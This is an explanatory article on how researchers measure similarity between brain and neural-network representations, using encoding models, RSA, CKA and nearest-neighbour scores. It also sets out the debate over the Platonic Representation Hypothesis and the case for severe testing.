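# Testing whether brains and neural networks converge on the same representations

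## How the representations of brains and networks are compared

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Its design is loosely based on the brain, and when a network and a brain process the same photographs, their internal activity is often similar. Researchers disagree about how far the resemblance goes and why it exists. Some hold that all sufficiently capable systems, brains and networks alike, come to represent the world in the same way. Others make the narrower claim that particular kinds of network resemble particular parts of the brain. The evidence for both claims consists largely of similarity scores, and different methods of computing them can give conflicting results for the same pair of systems.

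In this field, a representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a brain area or a network layer. Some neuroscientists use a stricter definition. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) reserves the word for activity that downstream neurons use in a way that contributes to behaviour. Most studies comparing brains with networks don't test that condition, because they have only activity data. Alignment here means the measured similarity between the representations of two systems, not the alignment of AI with human values.

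### Units, layers and training

A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. When a photograph is fed in as pixel values, a layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations, and that list of numbers is the layer's representation of the photograph.

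A network's architecture is how its units are connected. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. For each image patch or word, a transformer computes how much weight to give the other patches or words. A recurrent network feeds some of its activity back into itself.

Training sets the network's weights, which the architecture does not specify. The training data are the examples the network processes during training. The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, such as the network's accuracy at classifying photographs. Some objectives need no labels. Contrastive learning, for instance, adjusts the weights so that two altered copies of one photograph produce similar activations and different photographs produce different ones.

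Researchers can vary a network's architecture, objective and training data separately, which helps them identify why it resembles the brain. The study *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* used four networks trained on the same image collection. Two of them, ResNet50 and MoCo, share an architecture, but ResNet50 learned to classify images and MoCo learned with a contrastive objective, so architecture cannot explain any difference between their scores.

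### What the experimenters record

In nearly every comparison, experimenters present the same stimuli to the brain and the network and arrange the responses in two tables. Each row is a stimulus, and each column is a unit of the network or, in the brain's table, a neuron or small patch of tissue. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, write the tables as X, with n rows and p_x columns, and Y, with n rows and p_y columns. The rows match because both systems received the same n stimuli, but experimenters can't tell from the data which unit goes with which neuron. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, described this correspondence problem, and each of the metrics below is a way around it.

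Most human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one voxel contains about a million brain cells. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels, so fMRI covers the whole brain but at low resolution. It is also slow, because the blood responds a few seconds after the neurons do. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* describes the widely used Natural Scenes Dataset as containing the responses of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, up to three times each.

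Electrodes record the electrical activity of neurons directly, millisecond by millisecond, but they reach few cells. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, twelve laboratories inserted probes 699 times in 139 mice and recorded 75,708 well-isolated neurons, an average of 108 per insertion. A single fMRI voxel contains roughly ten thousand times as many cells as one insertion recorded. Recordings from monkeys, which supply much of the evidence on vision, have the same limit. One large dataset comes from 15 electrode arrays in three visual areas of two macaques, which viewed more than 20,000 images for a fifth of a second each.

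The network's table can be complete, then, while the brain's table is always a small or a blurred sample.

### Four ways to score similarity

**Encoding models** predict brain responses from network activations. For each voxel or neuron, a regression finds the weighted sum of activations that best reproduces its responses to a training set of stimuli. The experimenter then tests the fitted weights on stimuli left out of the fit, and the score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured responses. Testing on new stimuli is essential because a layer with at least as many units as there are training stimuli can usually fit the training responses perfectly, whatever its units respond to. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, recommend ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.

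An encoding score hardly depends on how the network arranges its information, because the regression weights are fitted to the brain data. Plain regression predicts the brain equally well if the activations are rotated, rescaled unit by unit, or mixed in any other way that a linear formula can undo, though a ridge penalty makes it somewhat sensitive to rescaling. The score also measures only how well the network predicts the brain area. A network can contain a great deal of information that the area lacks without scoring lower, because the regression can give that information a weight near zero.

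**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares two systems without any fitting. For each system, the researcher computes how dissimilar the activity patterns are for every pair of stimuli, for example as one minus their correlation or as the straight-line distance between them. The results form a square table with the stimuli along both sides. A recent experiment, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, used 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs. The score is the correlation between the two systems' tables. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, advise correlating ranks instead of raw values, because fMRI may distort the distances between neural patterns in ways that can't be specified in advance.

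RSA compares the dissimilarities between activity patterns, so its score doesn't depend on which units carry a distinction. Rotating all the patterns together doesn't change the straight-line distances between them. If the dissimilarities are compared by rank correlation, only their order affects the score. Stretching the responses of a single unit can change that order and therefore the score, whereas plain regression would undo the stretch.

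**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares tables of similarities among stimuli. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals a sum over all pairs of stimuli: the pair's similarity in one system times its similarity in the other. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Geometrically, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables.

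Rotating either system's activations, or multiplying them all by one number, does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) defend this sensitivity to stretching in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They argue that when networks are trained from different random starting weights, their activity tends to vary most along similar directions, so a metric that ignores stretching discards meaningful information. The drawback is that the directions with the most variation dominate the score.

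**Mutual nearest neighbours** measures only whether two systems place the same stimuli close together. For each stimulus, the researcher lists the k nearest stimuli in each system and calculates the fraction of the k that appear on both lists. The score is the average of these fractions over all stimuli. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used k = 10 with sets of about 1,000 stimuli. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave one the images and the other the captions. The score does not depend on the order of the neighbours or on the distances to other stimuli. Huh and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not be worth measuring. They also report that their first attempts, which used CKA, showed only a very weak trend, so their choice of metric affects how strong the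 case for convergence looks.

### The noise ceiling

A person's measured brain response to the same photograph varies from one viewing to the next. Breathing, attention and the scanner add variation that no model of the stimulus can predict. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach, given how reliable the brain data are.

For encoding models, researchers estimate the ceiling from repeated presentations of a stimulus, because a model could explain only the part of a voxel's response that recurs each time. The large macaque dataset therefore includes 100 held-out test images, each shown 30 times. Many papers report scores relative to the ceiling. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, for instance, divides the correlation by the ceiling and squares the result. With a ceiling of 0.8, a correlation of 0.6 would become 0.56,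 or 56 per cent of the variance that a model could explain.

For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from how well people's dissimilarity tables agree. Correlating each person's table with the group average gives an upper bound, which is slightly too high because the average includes that person. Leaving that person out of the average gives a lower bound. A model that falls short of the ceiling is flawed, but reaching a low ceiling is only weak evidence for a model, because better data might still show where it fails.

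### A worked example

Suppose a brain area with two neurons and a network layer with two units both respond to the same four pictures. The numbers are invented, contain no noise, and show how far activity is above or below each column's average.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 | −1 |
| Car | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2 | 1 |
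| Truck | −0.4 | −2.2 | −2 | −1 |

Unit 1 in the network separates animals from vehicles, and unit 2 separates the smaller member of each kind from the larger. Neither neuron in the brain separates either pair of groups cleanly, but the straight-line distances between pictures are identical in the two systems because the brain's patterns are a rotation of the network's. For example, cat and dog differ by 1.6 on neuron 1 and by 1.2 on neuron 2, a distance of √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2. In the network they differ by 0 on unit 1 and by 2 on unit 2, which is also a distance of 2. All four metrics give a perfect score of 1.

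Now triple the activity of unit 2 and leave everything else alone.

| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the original network | Distance in the altered network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Car and truck | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Cat and car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog and truck | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cat and truck | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Dog and car | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.2 |

An encoding model fitted by ordinary regression still scores 1. Neuron 1 used to equal 0.6 times unit 1 minus 0.8 times unit 2, and the regression now divides the second weight by three. Linear CKA falls to 400 / (√272 × √1552), or 0.62. RSA with rank correlation falls to 0.5, since the pairs that used to be closest now rank in the middle. Mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1 falls to 0, because each of the four pictures now has a different nearest neighbour in the network than in the brain. The cat's nearest neighbour,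 for example, is still the dog in the brain but is now the car in the network.

All of these scores are correct, because the altered network contains the same information as before but groups the pictures by size, whereas the brain groups them by kind. Changing the setting of a metric can also reverse its result. With k = 2, the cat's two nearest neighbours are the dog and the car in both systems, though in opposite orders, and the mutual nearest neighbours score returns to 1.

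The choice of stimuli can matter just as much. Huh and colleagues found, on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, that more capable language models align better with vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) applied the same metric to an enlarged set of about a million pairs and found a much weaker trend. Han and colleagues compared networks with other networks whose architecture they knew, and the type of image affected how clearly the scores identified the right architecture. Sometimes the scores failed to identify it at all. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a network's size alone can also inflate its scores. Any claim that a brain and a network are similar is therefore relative to the stimuli and metric used.

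## What the universal claim says and how it differs from narrower claims

Researchers often generalize from similarity scores well beyond the systems they compared, and two papers may use the word "universal" for quite different claims about representations. The table sets out six claims, from narrowest to broadest. In it, "resemble" and "share" mean scoring highly on a stated metric with stated stimuli. A dimension is a direction in a system's activity, such as a weighted sum of a network's units.

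| Claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Single match | At least one network resembles a given brain area. |
| Architecture-specific claim, resemblance version | Nearly all networks of a named kind resemble the area. |
| Architecture-specific claim, contrastive version | Networks of the named kind resemble the area more than comparable networks of other kinds do, because of their architecture. |
| Shared core | Some set of dimensions occurs in the brain and in nearly all trained networks, of many kinds. |
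| Universal agreement | Any two sufficiently capable systems, brains included, share most of their representations. |
| Universal convergence | Universal agreement holds, and it holds because all these systems capture the same structure in the world. |

Either architecture-specific claim can be true without the other. Suppose convolutional networks score 0.3 against a brain area, transformers score 0.2, and the noise ceiling is 0.8. If architecture explains the gap, the contrastive version is true of convolutional networks, even though they resemble the area poorly. If both kinds scored 0.7, the resemblance version would be true of both and the contrastive version of neither. Universal agreement among capable networks would make the contrastive version unlikely to hold for them, but architecture could still determine how much training a network needs to become capable.

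A shared core also requires at least one dimension that occurs in every system, not just overlap between every pair. Suppose one network represents colour and shape, another shape and texture, and a third texture and colour. Every pair shares a dimension, but no dimension occurs in all three. An average of pairwise scores can't distinguish this case from one in which all three share a single dimension.

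### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known form of the universal convergence claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues published in a 2024 position paper. It states that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even with different training objectives and different kinds of data, such as images and text. *An Ontology of Representations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, groups the hypothesis with others, including John Wentworth's Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, under the common idea that the world has a natural structure that any sufficiently capable intelligence must eventually discover.

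"Converging" refers to a trend. Huh and colleagues expect alignment to rise as networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, but they don't claim that present networks already agree. When they compared language models with vision models, the mutual nearest neighbours score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"Reality" means the events in the world that produce the data, and a statistical model of reality is a representation of how probable those events are, jointly. Huh and colleagues offer one formal candidate, based on pointwise mutual information (PMI):

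PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

PMI measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs in 10 per cent of time windows, they would occur together in 1 per cent by chance. If they occur together in 5 per cent, their PMI is log 5. In the proposed endpoint, the similarity between the representations of any two events equals their PMI, up to a constant. A vision model and a language model would have the same similarities between events, provided that every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text.

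Real data do not meet that condition, and Huh and colleagues list several exceptions. They apply the hypothesis only to systems that must perform well on many tasks, so a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane might share little. Systems that receive different information can't converge fully either, because no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a revised version, in which the information shared by two systems' inputs and the capacity of each system limit how closely they align. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions improved the alignment between language and vision models.

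The revision makes the hypothesis more plausible but much weaker. Two systems whose inputs overlap very little could have almost nothing in common and still be consistent with it. Universal agreement would then hold only among systems with similar information.

### From networks to brains

Huh and colleagues compared neural networks with other neural networks. In one experiment, they sorted 78 vision models by how many tasks each could do well and found that the more competent models represented a set of photographs more similarly. In another, they compared five vision models with 11 language models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Their paper discusses brains in one paragraph, which cites earlier studies and adds no new measurements. The neuroscientist Sander van Bree accordingly places the paper in machine learning,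 not neuroscience, in *When neural network representations converge* (2024).

Agreement among networks doesn't by itself imply agreement with brains. Two networks could have a CKA of 1 with each other while each has a CKA of 0.3 with a brain area. Networks also share features unrelated to the structure of the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers favour designs that run well on available hardware, which could make networks alike for reasons that don't apply to brains.

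Extending the hypothesis to brains requires assuming that brain activity reflects the same underlying reality as images and text, and that brains represent it in the same way as models do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes these assumptions and predicts that larger models should align better with brain data than smaller ones, models trained on many tasks better than models trained on few, and models that combine several kinds of data better than models limited to one. These predictions are useful, but confirming them would be weak evidence for universal convergence. Larger models might also align better because they extract more from data that humans produced, which would make them similar to humans in particular.

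The universal claim also requires brains to agree with one another. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) tests this with fMRI. Its method learns a separate representation for each person, then looks for a rotation that turns one person's representation into another's, without using paired images. The method recovers a shared space, which supports agreement among people, but a universal claim also has to cover animals with other senses and needs.

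### The Anna Karenina reading

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two opposite scenarios. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The name comes from the first line of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. In the "snowflakes" scenario, successful networks learn very different representations, even when only their random starting weights differ.

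Bansal and colleagues tested the two scenarios by stitching networks together. They connected the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trainable layer, then measured how much accuracy the combination lost. If the networks represent images in compatible ways, the loss should be small. For pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained with labels and the other without, the error rose by at most about 5 per cent. A weaker network improved when it was given early layers from a network trained on more data. Early layers with random weights performed badly, so the connecting layer could not have produced these results by itself.

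In the Anna Karenina scenario, all successful neural networks share the same representation. This corresponds to the universal claim, limited to networks. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis adds that the shared representation is a statistical model of reality.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger reading that applies Tolstoy's line to single dimensions. On this reading, dimensions that systems share capture the true structure of the world, and those they don't share are noise or error. This does not follow from successful systems being alike, because two good systems could agree on most things and still differ usefully on the rest. Bees, for example, see features of flowers in ultraviolet light that humans can't see, and it would be odd to call this difference an error in either species.

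Bosch and colleagues propose instead that systems align only as far as their senses, goals, data and other constraints overlap. They call this the Umwelt hypothesis, after a term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. If they are right, many differences between systems should follow from what each system needs and can sense, whereas on the Anna Karenina reading the differences should be unsystematic.

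The Anna Karenina reading also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on similarity. If a researcher dismissed every system that differs from the others as insufficiently capable, no finding could count against the claim. Huh and colleagues avoid this circularity by ranking vision models on a separate set of tasks. However, people chose those tasks, and there is no agreed scale for comparing a bat's competence with a language model's.

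### Sharing something and sharing everything

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that different systems share some representations. Bosch and colleagues allow that all animals may share certain basic features, but they disagree with proponents of the universal claim about how common such features are, how much they matter and why they arise.

How much networks share depends on whether one counts matching units or matching information. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five language models that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for individual units that respond to the same text in every model. In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1 per cent) passed the threshold, compared with about 4 per cent in the small version. If universality meant that networks have matching units, even near-identical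 networks would fail the test. But networks can carry the same information in different combinations of units, and RSA, CKA and encoding models can all detect such a match.

How much systems share is still ambiguous when we count dimensions instead of units. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, found that most dimensions of a vision network are specific to that network, but that fewer than ten widely shared ones account for nearly all of its measured similarity to the human brain. Any claim that systems share "most" of their representations therefore has to specify what "most" refers to, such as all of a network's dimensions or only those that account for its similarity to the brain.

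Some cases are hard to classify even with these distinctions. Suppose two networks process photographs of dogs, cars and hammers, and in both, each photograph's nearest neighbours belong to its own category. One network places cars close to hammers and far from dogs, and the other does the opposite. Their mutual nearest neighbours score could be perfect even though they arrange the three categories differently.

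These networks share only local structure. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. After they corrected scores for the effect of network size, convergence in overall geometry mostly disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. On their project page, they propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis limited to shared neighbourhoods. Their result is a problem for the Platonic version, which formally predicts that networks will come to agree on the whole table of similarities. The nearest-neighbour metric that Huh and colleagues chose can reach its maximum of 1 without that full agreement.

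A bat and a human share something in a different sense when both represent an obstacle. Bosch and colleagues point out that echolocation, vision and touch can all detect a solid object in the way. A suitable set of stimuli might therefore reveal a dimension common to both species. The human also represents the obstacle's colour, which echoes do not convey, so the case supports a shared core but not universal agreement. The case is also consistent with the revised Platonic hypothesis, because the two animals receive different information.

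The two accounts differ about what would happen if the bat had a larger brain and more experience. On the Platonic account, its representations should move closer to the human's, as far as their senses allow. Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences to remain because the animals would still have different bodies and goals. They also argue that bees would not acquire human representations even with more brain capacity and data.

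Different metrics can give very different scores to a network that contains a small brain-like part. Suppose a brain area has ten dimensions, and a network reproduces them exactly but also has 1,000 unrelated dimensions. Without noise, an encoding model would score 1, because the regression can ignore the unrelated dimensions. If all the dimensions vary equally and independently, linear CKA on a large set of stimuli would be √(10 / 1,010), or about 0.10. Bansal and colleagues use a similar example, with 1,000 random coordinates, to argue that CKA penalizes differences that have no effect on what a network can do.

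In this example, the network is more accurately described as containing the brain area's representation than as resembling it. The reverse is not true, because the brain area's ten dimensions could not predict the network's other 1,000. If many kinds of network contained the same ten dimensions, the shared core claim would be true, but the claim of universal agreement could still be false.

Whether the extra dimensions count as a real difference depends on what they do. Van Bree proposes considering only dimensions that causally contribute to how well a network performs its task. This would exclude random activity but keep dimensions that the network uses to recognize tumours.

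### The 2025 debate over model comparison

On 13 August 2025 the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) held a debate on these questions. Evelina Fedorenko of MIT and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University, who helped introduce RSA, moderated it. Mick Bonner of Johns Hopkins University and Eghbal Hosseini and Brian Cheung of MIT argued for universality. Bonner is a co-author of *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, and Cheung of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The critics were Jenelle Feather of Carnegie Mellon University, Alex Williams of the Flatiron Institute and New York University, and Tal Golan of Ben-Gurion University.

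The session's announcement, CCN's *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025), defines a "universal representation hypothesis" under which humans share the components that networks have in common but not those specific to individual networks. This is stronger than the shared core claim, which allows a single network to have further brain-like dimensions that other networks lack. It is weaker than universal agreement, because it allows networks to differ from one another by any amount outside the common part.

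According to the announcement, model comparison is futile if the hypothesis is true. Neuroscientists commonly build networks with different architectures or objectives, score each against brain data, and treat the best match as a clue to how the brain works. For example, if recurrent networks predicted a visual area best, that would suggest feedback matters there. This inference works only if some networks have brain-like features that others lack. If all the networks share every brain-like feature, they should predict the brain about equally well, and ranking them would reveal nothing about the brain's design.

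Van Bree thinks the trend that Chen and Bonner found is a bad sign for this kind of model comparison, though he notes that some networks might still have unusual dimensions that match the brain. He also thinks researchers could study networks to discover what a task requires. If many networks and the brain arrive at the same dimensions, the task itself may impose constraints that any efficient solution must satisfy.

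Comparing networks with brains would be "futile" only if the shared components explained everything in the brain data that a model could explain. Bosch and colleagues observe that alignment scores rarely reach the noise ceiling, so better models could still explain more brain activity. Comparisons can also show which conditions produce the shared components. Bosch and colleagues want researchers to compare a much wider range of networks, because the usual ones learn from photographs that people took and categories that people named. If networks with very different training did not resemble the human brain, the comparison would identify a limit of the shared representation.

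Part of the disagreement is about what scientists should look for. Phillip Isola, senior author on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, told Quanta Magazine that commonalities explain more than differences do. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He objects that their test used pictures and captions designed to contain nearly the same information, whereas much of what people encounter doesn't translate between images and words.

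### The dispute over the word "Platonic"

In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of objects outside. Huh and colleagues compare the training data to the shadows and the world that produced the data to the objects. They also compare their view to convergent realism, the position in the philosophy of science that successful theories get closer to the truth over time. Several philosophical critics accept that representations are similar but deny that the similarity reveals anything about the ultimate structure of reality.

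Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five theses that they believe Huh and colleagues run together:

- Representations learned from different kinds of data have a common structure.
- The common structure is growing.
- It represents the world accurately.
- Its accuracy is increasing.
- It represents the fundamental structure of reality.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that a common structure exists, and all the other claims depend on this. They reject the thesis about fundamental reality and take no position on the rest. Growing similarity and accuracy are separate matters, since systems could become more alike by acquiring the same mistakes.

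One of their objections is that representations can share a structure that wasn't caused by the thing they represent. The word for dragon lies near the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese language models, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. Another objection is that a shared representation of a quality such as "hot" need not pick out anything fundamental, because the quality can depend on the observer. Room-temperature water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in warm water.

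These examples are strong evidence against the reading that shared representations reveal the basic constituents of the world, but weaker evidence against the formal proposal. Huh and colleagues say that an "event" may be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Under that definition, a model could capture how often dragons appear alongside monsters in books and pictures, whether or not dragons exist. But "reality" then includes human culture, and the word "Platonic" adds little.

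*Reality and Practice* argues that the mathematics does not require an ideal reality behind the data, because the metrics compare relations among stimuli and the proposed endpoint is a statistic about what occurs together in the data. The paper offers an alternative, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which categories are useful groupings that arise from human practice. On this view, vision and language models agree because people use words and images together in a physical world, and the agreement could change as those practices change.

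*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a different problem, taken from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, about what a representation represents. Suppose that dogs trigger a certain state in a system, and that a horse in poor light sometimes triggers it too. The correlation alone does not determine whether the state means "dog", "dog or horse" or something else. Two systems that both responded this way would align perfectly, and their alignment score would not show whether either had made a mistake.

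Landau and Keren suggest that researchers examine how the rest of a system uses the state and whether this use leads to success or failure. Their objection applies to the step from similar activity patterns to a shared model of reality. It does not affect claims that the patterns are similar, which require no theory of meaning. They also describe a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. This reading leaves open what that structure ultimately is.

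The modest reading still includes a causal claim. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the common structure to patterns in the world as humans experience it, because humans wrote the texts, took the photographs and made the recordings. Networks trained on such material could have representations similar to one another's and to those in human brains because they all reflect the same human point of view. To distinguish this explanation from universal convergence, researchers need systems whose data, senses or goals are much less human.

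## Why the universal claim needs more evidence

If every convolutional network that researchers test resembles a certain visual area, that is good evidence for the resemblance version of the architecture-specific claim. The universal claim would still be far from established, because it covers kinds of system that nobody tested. It is also about why systems agree, and other causes could produce the same scores. Most networks in existing comparisons also learned from much the same photographs and texts, so a hundred matches may provide far less evidence than a hundred independent tests would.

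### An open class of systems

A random sample supports conclusions about the population it came from. Suppose a researcher picked 100 networks at random from all the convolutional networks ever trained on photographs, and all 100 resembled the brain area. The researcher could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of such networks fail to resemble it, because if 3 per cent failed, a sample of 100 would include at least one failure about 95 per cent of the time. But the result would put no limit on the failure rate among networks trained on sonar echoes, or among animals, because the sample could not have included them. The universal claim covers those networks and animals, along with systems nobody has built yet.

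Studies of universality have sampled a narrow range of networks and brain data. According to Bosch and colleagues, convolutional networks and transformers dominate these studies. Most of the vision networks learned from collections such as ImageNet and COCO, which contain static colour photographs at fairly low resolution, and most learned to classify objects or to satisfy one of a few label-free objectives. People in the Natural Scenes Dataset kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while they viewed photographs from relatively few semantic clusters. Smell and echolocation have received little attention.

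Every general law goes beyond a finite sample, so researchers don't need to test any fixed share of the systems that a universal claim covers. Newton's law of gravitation covers every pair of masses, and nobody has tested more than a tiny fraction of them. However, physicists tested it on falling bodies, moons, tides and comets, which have little in common except mass. A similar test for representations would use a sample that varies in senses, goals, bodies and data. A handful of unusual systems could provide more evidence for the universal claim than another thousand image classifiers.

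The universal claim could also be defended for networks, but not for brains, by arguing that only systems that learn from the vast record humans have produced ever become "sufficiently capable". If so, the existing sample covers the class fairly well. But animals don't learn to see from human-made datasets such as ImageNet, and some are very capable in ways that humans are not. Bosch and colleagues mention the Bogong moth, which has visual neurons tuned to form a compass from the stars.

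### Rival explanations

Even perfect agreement among all capable systems would not show that the structure of the world caused the agreement. The evidence also has to favour that cause over other possible causes.

The most obvious rival explanation for convergence is that the networks learn from human-made data. Ramidi and Scharp point out how much human vision shapes an ordinary photograph. It records light with wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, the band that human eyes detect. The photographer usually stands at human eye level, and JPEG compression discards details that people tend not to notice. So even two networks that learn from entirely different photo collections learn from data shaped by human vision.

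Training methods could also produce agreement. Contrastive objectives tend to spread a network's representations over the surface of a sphere. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that this may make separately trained networks easier to map onto one another. They compare the effect to ZIP compression, which gives a text and a spreadsheet the same file format even though their contents are organized differently.

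The table lists these rivals and two others, and the systems on which each predicts a weaker match than the universal claim does.

| Rival explanation | Why the systems would match | Where the match should weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made data | Photographs, texts and recordings reflect human senses and choices | Systems whose data no person selected or framed |
| Training methods | Similar objectives and normalization impose a similar geometry | Networks trained on the same data by very different methods |
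| Common ancestry | Related animals inherit similar brains | Distantly related species |
| Conditions on Earth | All available data reflect the same gravity, light and atmosphere | Systems that develop in a very different environment |

The last rival explanation is hard to test with real data. Even so, a claim that held only on Earth would still be interesting. Ramidi and Scharp propose simulated worlds as a partial substitute for real data. Researchers would set the underlying structure themselves, generate images, sounds and texts from it, and check whether separately trained networks recover it.

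The shared-data explanation overlaps with universality, as its proponents can point out, because the data come from the world and carry its structure. But the two explanations make different predictions about systems trained on other data. A network trained on sonar should come to resemble one trained on photographs if the structure of the world is responsible, at least to the extent that both kinds of data contain the same information, but not if the photographers' choices are responsible.

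Everyone accepts that most of these networks share human-made data, so the shared-data explanation adds no new cause, while the universal claim does. This weakens another argument for the universal claim, that one cause for all the agreement is simpler than several, though simplicity still counts for something.

In *Strong Inference* (1964), the biophysicist John Platt recommended that scientists approach such disputes by listing several alternative hypotheses, running a clean experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and repeating the process with the hypotheses that remain. Many comparisons between brains and networks don't fit this method, because every explanation in the table allows a network trained on photographs to resemble the human visual system.

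### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this kind of evidence is worth very little. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler, who had never met the child, immediately explained the case in terms of inferiority feelings and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper realized that Adler could use the theory to explain any behaviour, including both a man drowning a child and a man dying while trying to save one, so such confirmations showed only that Adler could interpret a case in the light of the theory.

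Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that starlight would bend when passing the Sun, and observers of the 1919 eclipse could have found that it did not. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they result from risky predictions, and that scientists should agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He added in a footnote that classical physics, with a ballistic theory of light, could account for about half of the bending. To favour Einstein over that rival, the observers had to measure how far the light bent, not just whether it did. Similarly, an alignment score above chance can't distinguish universal convergence from shared data when both predict some alignment.

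The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this idea into a general standard. Mayo (2024) holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws it had. That probability is the severity of the test. Under a weaker, minimal requirement, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in it.

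Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (2023) that researchers who compare networks with humans seldom apply severe tests. Mayo describes one of their examples in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). People and a network learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged, such as one part being above another. The network appeared to do as well as the people until the experimenters reversed the arrangement of the same parts. The people then changed their classifications, but the network did not. The original objects could not have revealed this difference because the same parts always appeared in the same arrangement.

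In a comment on Mayo's post, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers gives a more recent case. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted held-out data better than established cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and colleagues changed the materials, Centaur often recalled 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. A journal editor rejected their commentary, arguing that Centaur is not a theory and should not be expected to match people in extreme situations. That may be a fair defence of Centaur as a tool for prediction, but it does not justify inferring from Centaur's scores that it works the way people do.

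Bowers also says that reviewers prefer studies that find similarities, and that machine-learning conferences three times rejected a toolkit for testing networks on psychological experiments. This is one side's account, and Bowers also mentions a recent competition that did the opposite, in which researchers built tests to make models fail. But if reviewers do have this preference, it weakens the case for the universal claim more than for the resemblance version. The universal claim covers every capable system, so a few with very different representations would refute it. The resemblance version covers only "nearly all" networks of a kind, so it could still be true despite a few unpublished failures.

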